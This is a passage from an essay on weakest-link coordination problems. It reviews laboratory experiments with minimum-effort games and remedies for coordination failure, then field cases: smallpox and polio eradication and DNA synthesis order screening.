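Uncertainty about the threshold thus did great damage under the weakest-link rule but no significant damage under summation, the reverse of what the equilibria suggest. Under both rules, average contributions were about the same with known and uncertain thresholds. The harm under the weakest-link rule came from a few people. With pledges and a known threshold, 99 of the 100 subjects gave 15 or more, and the one who gave less caused the only failure among ten groups. With an uncertain threshold, 17 gave less than 15, including five who gave nothing. Four of the ten groups had a member who gave less than 10, which made failure certain. Under summation with an uncertain threshold,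 almost a third of subjects gave less than 15, but a quarter gave everything they had and made up for much of the shortfall.

The uncertain threshold itself explains part of the drop from 90 to 15 per cent, apart from any doubt about other people. The most common contribution was still 15, but if everyone had given 15, the chance of success would have been only 55 per cent. Guaranteeing success also cost more, because all ten players had to give all 20 of their tokens. But Carlsson and colleagues also tried a narrow range, from 14 to 16, in which each player needed to give just one more token than in the known case to remove all risk. The average probability of success was only 46 per cent, even with pledges. The extra cost is a less convincing explanation for that result.

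When the threshold was known, groups usually met it if they had exchanged pledges. Without pledges, seven out of ten failed. Under the weakest-link rule, a player has little reason to break a pledge if the others keep theirs, and with a known threshold 77 per cent of subjects gave exactly what they had pledged. Everyone who had given less than 15 tokens in the first round now pledged more. When the threshold was uncertain, subjects had no obvious number to agree on. About a third pledged all 20 tokens, others pledged less, and only half of all subjects gave exactly what they had pledged. Pledges may still have helped, but the statistical evidence for the rise from 2 to 15 per cent is weak.

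Every subject played without pledges first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Carlsson and colleagues consider this unlikely, because subjects learned nothing about the first result before playing again.

Carlsson and colleagues largely copied the design of earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, but their finding about summation conflicts with those experiments, in which uncertainty lowered the chance of success under summation from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg's subjects pledged about as much as the Viennese students but on average gave only half of what they had pledged. They had also played five practice rounds, which may have taught them not to trust pledges. Carlsson and colleagues cannot say whether this explains the difference, so it is too early to conclude that summation problems withstand uncertainty. The result for the weakest-link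 rule has no such conflict, but it comes from a single experiment with eight to ten groups in each condition.

### How common is failure?

Devetag and Ortmann conclude from experiments up to 2006 that coordination failure is the exception, and they extend this conclusion to life outside the laboratory. They accept that large groups fail in the original design, but they argue that this design combines many of the conditions that make coordination hard, and that changing almost any of them helps. Groups do better when effort costs less, when the steps between effort levels are finer, when they play more rounds, or when they can talk. Most of these changes also make the experiment more like ordinary life, where people talk and deal with each other repeatedly.

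In an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, eight people met in changing pairs for 75 rounds of stag hunts. The payoffs and the labels of the choices varied from round to round, so players could not just repeat what had worked before. Even when the safe choice was risk-dominant, players made the risky, efficient choice 65 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 per cent of the time in the last ten.

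This is good evidence about pairs, but most safety measures involve more parties. The experiment that Devetag and Ortmann cite for finer steps used groups of five and seven, but it did not measure a group's effort by the strict minimum. Their argument is strongest on communication, which also helped the groups of ten in Vienna.

Berninghaus and Ehrhart's 1998 evidence that longer play helps groups coordinate has since become weaker. They had groups of eight play for 10, 30 or 90 rounds and scaled the payoffs to keep the total at stake the same. The share of groups that reached the best equilibrium rose from one in six over 10 rounds to three in six over 30 and five in six over 90. If a long future makes people willing to accept small early losses to lead others to higher effort, lasting relationships between firms or states should help a great deal.

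Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, tested this with 78 groups of four subjects in Copenhagen. They varied the number of rounds and the stakes per round separately, because either could have produced the earlier result. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the best equilibrium, as did four of the 40 that played 50 rounds. Multiplying the stakes by five also made no difference to the outcome. Players with low stakes changed their choices more often, but this did not lead them to higher effort. When the experimenters formed new groups, effort rose for a few rounds and then fell again.

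The new study was large enough that it would very probably have detected an effect of the size that Berninghaus and Ehrhart reported, but its design differed from theirs. Effort cost two thirds of its benefit instead of half, which makes it riskier to choose high effort before others do. Subjects also could no longer revise their choices within a time limit in each round. A long horizon may therefore help when effort is cheaper, but it does not reliably prevent coordination failure on its own.

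Gärtner and colleagues raised the cost of effort because they expected Danish subjects to find the usual game too easy. In *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had run standard experiments in Copenhagen and found that groups often reached the best equilibrium, even with six members. Groups with a larger share of Danes had a higher minimum effort. Riedl and colleagues describe the results for groups of nine as mixed. In Gärtner and colleagues' later study, Danish subjects started with higher efforts, but groups with more Danes did not end up better coordinated. National differences in what people expect of strangers may therefore decide the outcome when the cost of effort is fairly low but make little difference when it is higher.

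Much of the dispute is about which experiments are typical. Failure is clearly the usual result when there are more than a few players, substantial costs and no communication, as in the Copenhagen study, where 71 of the 78 groups missed the best equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann are right that these conditions are artificial, but actors deciding whether to adopt a real precaution can face similar ones, for instance if competitors are legally barred from discussing it or cannot see what the others do. Devetag and Ortmann also acknowledge that a summary of experiments cannot settle how common failure is outside the laboratory, because researchers choose which conditions to study.

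### From students to firms and states

An experimenter who changes only the cost of effort can be fairly sure that the change caused the difference in behaviour, but less sure of the size of the effect, which depends on the players and the stakes.

Subjects in the 1990 experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours, and a player who chose 7 instead of 1 risked 60 cents in a round. The fivefold increase in Copenhagen raised the most that anyone could earn in a round from 16 cents to 81 cents. Results at these stakes don't show how people behave when a mistake could bankrupt a company or kill thousands. Subjects also could not lose money. Real losses could make players more cautious about relying on others, but they could also make neglect less attractive. Devetag and Ortmann cite experiments by Cachon and Camerer in which players avoided choices that guaranteed a loss, which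 led them to the best equilibrium.

Nearly all the subjects were university students, and the Danish results show that even students in different countries can behave differently. Gärtner and colleagues found that the personal trait most closely associated with successful coordination was a tendency to check one's first, intuitive answer to a problem, as measured by a short test. Firms and governments choose their decision-makers and usually have several people examine a decision. In an experiment by Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, cited by Riedl and colleagues, small teams acting as single players coordinated better than individuals did. An organisation might do better still, but its staff can have their own reasons for neglecting a precaution that its leaders want.

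Subjects also played anonymously. In Maastricht they knew one another only by letters, and in Virginia they sat in separate booths. Airlines and states know who their partners are and have dealt with them before. They can negotiate, inspect each other's work and retaliate in other areas, which should make failure less likely than in the laboratory. But laboratory players have identical payoffs, and in most of these experiments they learned the minimum after every round. Real parties often have unequal stakes and may discover the weakest link only after an accident.

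Most experiments also let groups try again after a failure. For a precaution against a disaster that could happen only once, behaviour in the first round may be the best guide. In Copenhagen, the average player started with an effort of about 5 out of 7, but the average minimum in these groups of four was between 2.5 and 2.8.

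## Laboratory evidence: what raises the minimum

In the groups that collapsed, most players began with fairly high effort, then lowered it after a few others chose low effort. A remedy can target those few by excluding them, constraining their choices or rewarding them for doing more. It can also give the other players a reason to trust one another before the decline begins. Experimenters have tried both approaches, mostly with the seven-level game or a close variant.

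### Refusing careless partners

Riedl and colleagues ran a second version of their Maastricht experiment, in which players could choose whom to deal with. In each round, players picked an effort level and also decided, for each other member of the group, whether to propose an interaction. Two players interacted only if both proposed it. Player $i$ then earned

$$\pi_i = \frac{n_i}{n-1}\,(20\,m_i - 10\,e_i + 60),$$

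where $n_i$ is the number of partners and $m_i$ is the lowest effort among player $i$ and those partners. If everyone interacts with everyone, this is the standard game. A player with no partners earns nothing.

Excluding a careless player protects the careful players and penalises the careless one. Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1. If nobody refuses anybody, the seven careful players earn 10 points each and the careless one earns 70. If the seven all refuse the eighth, each still has six partners and earns $6/7 \times 130$, or about 111 points, while the careless player earns nothing.

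Equilibrium theory gives little reason to expect an improvement from letting players refuse partners. This freedom adds many new equilibria, including some in which the group splits into isolated cliques, but the only stochastically stable outcome is still for everyone to interact at the lowest effort. The players behaved very differently than this predicts, as these averages over 30 rounds show.

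| | Fixed, 8 players | Free choice, 8 players | Fixed, 24 players | Free choice, 24 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effort | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| Average minimum | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |

With free choice, nine of the ten groups of 8 reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. In two of the three groups of 24, everyone chose 7 from round 10 until at least the second-to-last round.

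Players almost never excluded someone who had matched or exceeded their own effort, but they excluded their lowest-effort partners in 38.5 per cent of cases. The excluded players then raised their effort more than 70 per cent of the time, and most kept proposing to interact with the person who had refused them. Once they raised their effort, the others took them back. In the groups of 24, the share of possible pairs that interacted fell from 88 per cent in the first round to 59 per cent in the third, then recovered to at least 97 per cent from round 11. By then exclusion was rare, so an observer who saw only the later rounds could have missed its role in raising effort.

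In about half of all cases, players who dropped a partner earned less in the short term. For example, if two of a player's seven partners choose 6 and the rest choose 7, dropping both reduces the player's earnings from 110 points to 93. The large groups that could choose their partners did not start to out-earn the fixed ones until round 6.

In the 2016 version of the study, Riedl and colleagues found that the result held when they changed the payoffs or the information players received. Free choice of partners helped even when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player. The careful players' ability to protect themselves may therefore matter as much as the penalty of exclusion.

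This remedy works by relaxing the weakest-link rule. A player who drops one careless partner in a group of 24 loses only a twenty-third of the possible benefit and is then safe from that partner. On Anarchia, a flood reaches everyone, so nobody can protect themselves by dropping a careless neighbour. Some cases fall in between, such as Riedl and colleagues' example of a bad neighbour whom one can escape only by moving away and losing the good neighbours too.

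### Making dependence run one way

A group can also limit the damage from a careless member by changing who depends on whom. In an experiment in Sydney, each player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among only some group members. Some groups of six formed a chain, where player 1 depended on nobody, player 2 on player 1, player 3 on player 2, and so on. In a denser version, each player depended on everyone earlier in the order.

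Player 1 faces no risk and should choose 7. Player 2 can work this out and should do the same, as should each player after that, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 7. By the tenth round, average effort was 6.5 in the chains and 6.7 in the denser groups, although effort cost two thirds of its benefit. Two groups of 12 with the denser arrangement ended with every player choosing 7.

The experimenters then added a single link to other groups, so that player 1 also depended on player 6. This turned the chains into rings. Average effort in the last round was only 4.9 in the rings and 2.1 in the denser groups. With the extra link, one player's doubt could spread around the whole group and back to that player.

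Each player in a ring depends on one neighbour, and rings of three, four and six players did about equally well. How many people each player directly depends on therefore seems to matter more than the size of the ring. But depending on a neighbour is not always better than belonging to a small closed group. *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination* (Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel, 2002) describes an earlier experiment by Keser and colleagues with a three-player game. Players arranged in a circle settled on the safe, inefficient choice, while those who kept the same partners learned to make the efficient one.

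A firm can arrange its work so that later stages depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. Countries exposed to the same disease can't easily do this, because an infection can cross a border in either direction.

### Binding members to the lowest proposal

The citizens of Anarchia might instead form an association that never requires anyone to do more than they want. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested this kind of institution with groups of eight students in Innsbruck. After ten rounds of the standard game, some groups could form an institution in each of the next ten rounds. Players first said whether they wanted to join. They then learned how many others did, and the institution formed only if every volunteer confirmed. Each member proposed an effort level, and the computer imposed the lowest proposal on all members. Players outside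 the institution chose their own effort levels at the same time.

Over the last ten rounds, the minimum effort averaged 4.43 in groups that could form an institution and 1.48 in groups that could not. The institution closed just over half the gap between 1.48 and the optimum of 7. It also stopped the downward trend in effort.

Full membership removes the strategic risk of proposing 7, because no member contributes more than the lowest proposal. Even so, all eight players joined in only 41 of 90 cases, and full membership became rarer over time. When everyone did join, the average minimum was only 5.63, since one cautious or mistaken proposal was enough to lower it for all. Caparrós and colleagues can explain this result only with a model in which players make errors.

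They also tried a harsher game, in which anyone whose effort exceeded the group's minimum earned nothing. Players then almost always refused to confirm an institution that left somebody out, and 45 of the 48 they did confirm had all eight members. The average minimum was 3.54 with the option and 1.67 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. One of the nine groups without the option had chosen 7 in every round. Excluding that group makes the difference significant, but this is weak evidence because the exclusion was made after the results were known.

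Caparrós and colleagues call the institution weak because it has no sanctions and cannot overrule a member. It is very strong in one respect, however, because the computer carries out the decision, so a member cannot agree to an effort of 5 and then supply 2. Outside the laboratory, the institution would need some form of inspection or enforcement, as would the matching promises discussed earlier.

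### Messages, oaths and leaders

Blume and Ortmann (2007) let players send costless, non-binding messages before they chose, and found that even messages with very little content could bring groups quickly to the efficient equilibrium. It is not obvious why this works, because a player can have a reason to send an untrue message. A player who plans to choose 4, for example, does better if everyone else chooses at least 4, and so might announce 7 to encourage them. Game theorists say that such a message is not *self-signalling*. Blume and Ortmann suggest that this incentive and the risk in the game itself help explain why players did not all send the same message. Players whose messages changed over time may have been trying to negotiate.

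Players seem to coordinate better when their messages are more binding. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages in a classic coordination game. Coordination increased by nearly 50 per cent, senders told the truth more often and receivers trusted them more. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players of the minimum-effort game commit to their messages step by step. In theory, this procedure should lead only to the efficient outcome. In the laboratory, it produced higher efficiency than several forms of non-binding communication.

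A single leader has a harder task. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, tested leaders in groups of four at the University of Nottingham, with efforts of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. They borrowed payoffs from Brandts and Cooper's 2006 experiment on groups that had already failed:

$$\pi_i = 6 \cdot \min(e_1, \dots, e_4) - 5 \cdot e_i + 200.$$

A player who chooses 40 instead of 0 gains 40 points if the other three also choose 40, but loses 200 if any of them chooses 0. Choosing 40 therefore raises the player's expected score only if each of the other three is at least about 94 per cent likely to choose 40.

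Some leaders suggested a number before everyone chose, and others made their own choice first for the rest to see. In 27 groups, the leader appeared after ten rounds, when the minimum had fallen to zero. Average effort rose briefly, but all 27 groups were back at a minimum of zero in round 20. Groups with a leader from the start did somewhat better, and 30 to 40 per cent of them kept the minimum above zero.

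Dong and colleagues also asked followers how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. A sizeable minority would choose zero effort whatever the leader did. With one such follower in the group, the leader and the other followers would do best to choose zero too. Many leaders were timid, but the followers' answers show that higher effort would not have raised the leaders' earnings.

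Leading by example worked less well here than it does in theory when players move in sequence and each sees all the earlier choices. The three followers saw the leader's choice but not one another's, so each still had to guess what the other two would do.

Advice also has limits when people know different things. Brandts and Cooper (2025) studied a different game, in which agents must share private information as well as coordinate to reach an efficient outcome. Managers' advice did not raise the total surplus, although it does in weakest-link games. On average, groups did better than the safe outcome only when the manager made the decisions after an unrestricted three-way chat.

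### Starting under easier conditions

Every effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so a group that reaches a high level with help may be able to stay there after the help ends. In a public goods game, by contrast, people have a reason to stop contributing as soon as a subsidy ends.

In a 2006 experiment, Brandts and Cooper used this property to help groups of four recover from low effort by temporarily increasing the reward for a higher minimum. With the payoffs above, a player needs to be 83 per cent sure that all three others will choose high effort. If a bonus doubled the benefit from 6 to 12, 42 per cent would be enough. Effort rose, and groups that had reached high effort could stay there even after the bonus shrank. According to Dong and colleagues, increasing the benefits of coordination generally produced smaller improvements than communication did.

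In the 1990 experiment, by contrast, effort in the large groups collapsed when it became costly again after being free. Those groups were much larger, but what players could learn about each other may also have mattered. A player who chooses 7 when effort is free reveals nothing about whether they would choose it when effort is costly. Under a bonus, high effort remains costly, so choosing it shows the others that a player is prepared to take some risk.

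Roberto Weber's 2006 experiment began with very small groups, which usually coordinate well, and added players slowly, letting the newcomers see what the group had achieved. With the standard payoffs, high effort is worthwhile among twelve strangers only if each is about 94 per cent reliable. If eleven established members are sure of one another, they need to be only 50 per cent confident in the twelfth.

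Riedl and colleagues report that groups grown in this way to as many as nine members reliably stayed above the lowest effort but rarely reached full efficiency. At twelve members, about a third of groups sometimes reached full effort. Slow growth thus lets larger groups succeed than would otherwise be likely, but someone has to control who enters and when. It can't help when all the relevant parties are already involved, as when every country is exposed to the same disease.

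### Sharing the proceeds according to effort

In the standard game, everyone receives the same benefit from the group's minimum. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025) instead let players negotiate how to divide the benefit. Each of five players had 60 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The group then received a common fund worth ten times the lowest contribution. A randomly selected member proposed how to divide the fund, and the proposal passed if at least three of the five voted for it. If it failed, the next proposer was again drawn at random. Players changed groups after every game, so they could not build a reputation.

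The table gives averages over ten games. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum.

| How players divided the fund | Average contribution | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 17 | 43% |
| Bargaining, with contributions visible | 38 | 60% |
| The same, with 150 extra tokens in the fund | 41 | 65% |
| Bargaining, with contributions hidden | 18 | 48% |

If nobody contributed anything, efficiency would be 50 per cent. Players with equal shares or hidden contributions therefore did worse than if they had contributed nothing. With visible contributions, bargaining produced a gain, but the efficiency figure implies an average minimum of only about 25 tokens out of 60.

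Contributions in the first game were similar in all four conditions, so players did not foresee the effect of bargaining. They learned it from the divisions that groups approved. Each extra token a player contributed went with about 1.75 extra tokens from the fund when contributions were visible, which more than covered its cost, but only about 0.6 when they were hidden. Players with equal shares could also see contributions but could not reward them. As in the fixed groups in Maastricht, seeing contributions seems to help only if players can act on what they see.

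Who makes the proposals also matters. High contributors tied the shares they offered more closely to contributions, while low contributors tried to keep more for themselves. Baranski and colleagues therefore let members endorse one another for the role of proposer, expecting contributions to rise. They rose in three of the six sessions and fell in the other three. Early endorsements had gone more to high contributors in the sessions that did better, but six sessions are too few for a firm conclusion. A fixed rule that made each member's chance of proposing proportional to their contribution worked better, with higher contributions than when everyone had an equal chance.

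Partners in a law firm can divide their profits this way. Safety is harder to divide, because people on an island protected from flooding cannot give a larger share of that protection to whoever built the best dike. They would need a separate source of money, or some other benefit they could withhold.

### Competition between groups

Bornstein and colleagues had groups of seven students in Barcelona play the standard game for ten rounds, each competing against another group. Members of the group with the higher minimum received the usual payoffs, and members of the other group received nothing. If the groups tied, everyone received half the usual payoff. The average minimum in the last round was 4.1, compared with about 2.2 in groups that did not compete. The individual choices in the paper's appendix give 3.8 for the competing groups instead of 4.1.

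Competition removed the safe option. In the ordinary game, a player who chooses 1 is sure of 70 points, but under competition that player's group can at best tie, which pays 35. Losing groups earned nothing, so their players risked nothing by raising their effort if they expected to lose again. A group's minimum rose after 51 per cent of defeats. Among groups that saw each other's results but did not compete, it rose after 20 per cent of the rounds in which they had done worse than the other group.

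This success did not necessarily benefit the players. In one pairing, everyone in both groups chose 7 for the last three rounds, so the groups tied and each player earned 65 points. They would have earned 70 if everyone had chosen 1 without competition. An employer or government that cares only about the minimum might accept that loss, but the players would have reason to object.

A milder contest avoided this problem by paying both groups normally and giving each winner a 100-peseta bonus. The average minimum in the last round was 3.5, not significantly higher than without competition. Both contests also require each group to have its own minimum. Two halves of Anarchia could not compete to keep their land dry, because a flood in one half would reach the other.

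### When the careless actor cannot be excluded, observed or paid

| Remedy | Can it work without exclusion? | Without observing individual effort? | Without payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing partners | No | No | Yes |
| Binding bodies and commitments | Yes | Only if compliance is automatic | Yes |
| Bargaining over the proceeds | Yes | No | No |
| Temporary bonus for a higher minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
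| Competition between groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slow growth | No, someone must control entry | Yes | Yes |
| Non-binding messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A group that can observe a careless member but can neither exclude nor pay them may still be able to penalize them. Dong and colleagues cite experiments in which fines after each round raised efficiency, and others in which messages of disapproval helped prevent failure.

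If the group cannot observe the member either, non-binding messages are the only measure in the table it can still use. Without knowing who is careless, it can also make the precaution cheaper for everyone, reduce the number of parties whose care is essential, or set a clear common target. The pledges in Vienna worked well when the threshold was known, and each player needed the others to be only about 83 per cent reliable, even in groups of ten. In Nottingham the figure was 94 per cent in groups of only four, and leaders' suggestions achieved little. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as that everyone made a pledge in Vienna while only the leader spoke in Nottingham. But the comparison suggests that talk is most useful when players need only moderate confidence in one another.

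Talk can remove doubt about what others will do, but it does little about a player who will choose low effort regardless. In one of the Maastricht groups of 24 whose members could choose whom to interact with, one player repeatedly returned to low effort. Some of the others eventually excluded that player permanently, and on average only 5 of the 23 proposed to interact with them in a given round. The other players kept choosing 7 among themselves. In a fixed group, that one player would have set the minimum for all 24.

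## Field evidence: disease eradication and DNA synthesis screening

Unlike the players in Maastricht, countries that share a disease cannot drop a careless partner. An infection that survives in one country can return to all the rest, so a disease disappears for good only when every country has eliminated it. Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO's member states declared it eradicated in 1980. Earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed.

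### The eradication game

Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, combines epidemiology with game theory to work out when countries would eradicate a disease without outside pressure. The model starts from the basic reproductive rate $R_0$, the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction $p$ of the population is immune through vaccination, each case leads to only $(1-p)R_0$ new ones. The disease dies out if coverage reaches

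$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}.$$

Polio has an $R_0$ of about 6, so $p_c$ is about 83 per cent. For measles, $R_0$ can be more than twice as high, and $p_c$ is then about 92 per cent or more. With $N$ countries, eradication requires

$$\min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N) \geq p_c.$$

Whether the disease survives depends on the country with the lowest vaccination coverage. The threshold makes this different from the standard minimum-effort game, in which a player's best response is to do more when the others do more. Below the threshold, a country imports fewer infections when its neighbours vaccinate more people, so its best response is to vaccinate fewer of its own.

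People within a country also have a reason not to get vaccinated as coverage approaches $p_c$, because an unvaccinated person's risk of infection approaches zero and eventually no longer justifies the cost and side effects of a vaccination. Suppose an infection costs a person ten times as much as a vaccination. In the model, voluntary coverage in an isolated country where $R_0$ is 6 then stops at 81.7 per cent, below the 83.3 per cent needed to eliminate the disease. To eliminate it, a government therefore has to step in even if no other country is involved.

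Whether a government completes the elimination of a disease depends on how the large one-time cost of doing so compares with the smaller annual cost of living with the disease forever. Suppose completing elimination would cost each country 100 million dollars, while vaccination and illness cost each country 7 million a year when the disease circulates everywhere. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, paying 7 million a year forever is equivalent to paying 140 million today, so every country would gain if they all eliminated the disease.

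Now suppose all countries but one have finished. The last one no longer imports infections, so living with the disease becomes cheaper for it. If the annual cost falls to 6 million, equivalent to 120 million today, the last country still gains by finishing. Universal eradication is then an equilibrium, but so is universal failure, because a country that finishes alone will import the disease again from its neighbours. If the annual cost falls to 4 million, equivalent to 80 million today, the last country does better to stop short, and more trust between countries will not change that. The other countries would have to pay it to finish or penalise it for not finishing.

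Barrett concludes that coordination will not always be enough, because the last country ignores the benefit of its decision to other countries, but this problem arises only under fairly narrow conditions. Let $c$ be the cost of a vaccination, $b$ the cost of an infection, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the disease crosses borders more easily. With an $R_0$ of 6 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, Barrett's condition for the last country to eliminate the disease fails only if $\alpha b$ is less than about 5 per cent of $c$. Smallpox was often fatal and vaccination was cheap, so a world of identical countries should have had little trouble eradicating it.

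### Why smallpox eradication nearly failed

Real countries differed in their capacity to eliminate smallpox. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) agrees that free-riding should not have stopped them, but points out that some lacked the capacity. Other countries had to supply what was missing, much as the low-cost firm in the earlier example could pay for its partner's protection.

Countries that had already eliminated smallpox had good reason to want it eradicated everywhere. They still had to guard against its return, as Botswana learned when the disease came back from South Africa, and eradication would let them stop vaccinating. Barrett puts the benefits of eradication at about 90 times its costs in the earlier paper and at more than 400 times in the later one.

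Even so, governments gave it very little money. WHO's members approved the first budget, $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, by a margin of two votes. In the first seven years, all donors together contributed less than $200,000 a year in cash. That figure excludes help in kind, such as the Soviet Union's large donations of vaccine, but WHO's official history describes a continual shortage of resources that lasted into the final months. D.A. Henderson, who led the campaign, wrote that it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins".

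Donors were reluctant at first partly because malaria eradication had just failed. That failure cannot explain why contributions stayed small after the campaign had shown that smallpox could be eradicated. *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes this to free-riding among the donor countries. Vaccination followed the weakest-link rule, but paying for it followed the summation rule, because one donor's money could replace another's. Each donor could therefore hope that others would pay. Theory suggests that even this should not have been a serious obstacle, presumably because the benefits were so large that one rich country could have paid the whole bill and still gained. The campaign succeeded, as the theory predicts, but its success was much less secure than the theory implies.

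### Polio: the last districts

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation, has worked to eradicate polio since 1988. According to EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan*, the number of children paralysed has fallen by 99 per cent. The remaining one per cent has been hard to eliminate. The table shows wild polio cases, and the figures up to 2025 are from WHO (2026).

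| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 176 | 140 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 | At least 54 |

The figure for 2026 combines two national counts. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) gives 42 for Afghanistan by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026) gives 12 for Pakistan by 4 December, down from 31. These are the only two countries where wild polio has never stopped circulating. By 26 August, GPEI (2026) had counted only 22 wild cases worldwide, two fewer than at the same point in 2025. Afghan health authorities attribute the increase in Afghanistan to the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. The virus also travels much further, and in 2021 and 2022 WHO recorded nine wild cases in countries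 that had been free of it.

Polio can also come from the vaccine. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from person to person where too few people are immune, and regain the ability to paralyse. GPEI counted 130 such cases by 26 August 2026, nearly six times the number of wild cases. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) lists 27 in South Sudan and six in Somalia by 25 November. Local success can be insecure. In Uganda, independent assessors declared an outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2 polio over in 2026, but sewage samples from Kampala on 3 November contained type 2 virus again.

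If the wild poliovirus disappears, vaccine-derived polio will create another weakest-link problem. Countries would like to stop vaccinating, but any country that kept using the live vaccine could expose the others to new outbreaks as their immunity declined. They would all have to stop using the live vaccine, and each would have to be confident that the others had stopped.

### Unwilling or unable?

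In the minimum-effort game, low effort is always a choice because any player can do more at a higher cost. But a government that cannot reach some of its children can't choose to vaccinate them, so its low vaccination coverage is weak evidence of what it wants.

Pakistan is clearly making an effort. Its campaign for 12 to 18 December 2026 aims to vaccinate more than 45 million children in 167 districts. Ten of the year's first 12 cases were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, four of them in Bannu district, where security restrictions have kept vaccination teams from reaching some children. Some parents refuse the vaccine because militants and hard-line clerics falsely claim that it causes infertility. In November, suspected militants killed two police officers guarding a vaccination team. Assurances from other countries cannot solve these problems. Money can pay for vaccinators and guards, but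 it cannot by itself get them into a district or persuade parents to trust them.

Some of the people whose cooperation matters do not share the goal of eradication, so the players no longer agree on which outcome is best. Liam Donaldson, who heads the polio programme's independent monitoring board, wants governments in the region to take more of the lead. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’* reports that he thinks this could counter the perception that eradication is something "the West wants", and so reduce boycotts and attacks.

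These obstacles are local, so national averages can hide them. Suppose 95 per cent of a country's people live where vaccine coverage is 90 per cent, and the rest live where it is 40 per cent. National coverage is 87.5 per cent, which is above polio's threshold of 83 per cent, but the virus can survive in the area with low coverage. The condition $\min(p_i) \geq p_c$ applies to communities whose members mix mainly with each other, and there are many more of these communities than countries.

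Eradication also depends on donors' willingness to pay. TRT World's *WHO warns US cuts may delay polio eradication* reported early in 2025 that the programme was missing $133 million it had expected from the United States that year, on top of a $2.4 billion shortfall up to 2029. Saudi Arabia had just given $500 million, but a Gates Foundation spokesperson said that no foundation could fill the American gap. *World Polio Day* (Levin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Britain had decided to end its direct funding too.

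GPEI has less money, so its plan for 2026 concentrates on the areas of highest risk in Afghanistan and Pakistan. This is the right priority under the weakest-link rule, as long as the places that receive less money do not become the next weakest links, as some in Africa may. Ake (2026), in *World Polio Day*, reports that WHO's regional director, Mohamed Janabi, warned that concentrating on high-risk areas leaves other vulnerable communities without adequate protection. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, nobody had funded the extra vaccination rounds needed against an outbreak. Neighbouring countries can achieve a good deal when they act together. Joint campaigns in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Namibia reached more than 10 million children in March 2026.

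### Screening orders for DNA

Governments know roughly where polio survives, but they may not know which supplier will fill a dangerous order for DNA. Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a genetic sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could try to buy its parts the same way.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how companies can screen DNA synthesis orders. A company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether anything about the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. The two checks complement each other, since a hospital laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that a stranger with no laboratory has no good reason to order. But a buyer refused by one company can try another,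 so a single lax supplier can undo the screening done by all the others. Such a buyer could harm everyone, unlike the attacker in the weakest-target game.

To screen orders, a company has to pay for software and for specialists who examine the orders that the software flags. Most of their work is on orders from innocent customers. If a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, its staff must examine 1,000 harmless orders. These checks also cause delays, which can drive customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

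The outcome follows the weakest-link rule, but the companies are probably not playing a minimum-effort game. A pandemic would harm the whole world, and a company's owners would bear only a tiny share of the loss. If that share were their only consideration, screening would not be worth its cost even if every competitor screened. Yet many of the major companies screen voluntarily although some competitors do not. Concern for their reputation, fear of lawsuits or conscience must outweigh the cost for them. These companies do not need assurance that their competitors will screen, and such assurance would do little to persuade a company that sees no benefit in screening. The companies that do not screen need a legal requirement or a commercial reason to start. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports that the American industry supports binding rules,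 which would stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

### Who has to screen

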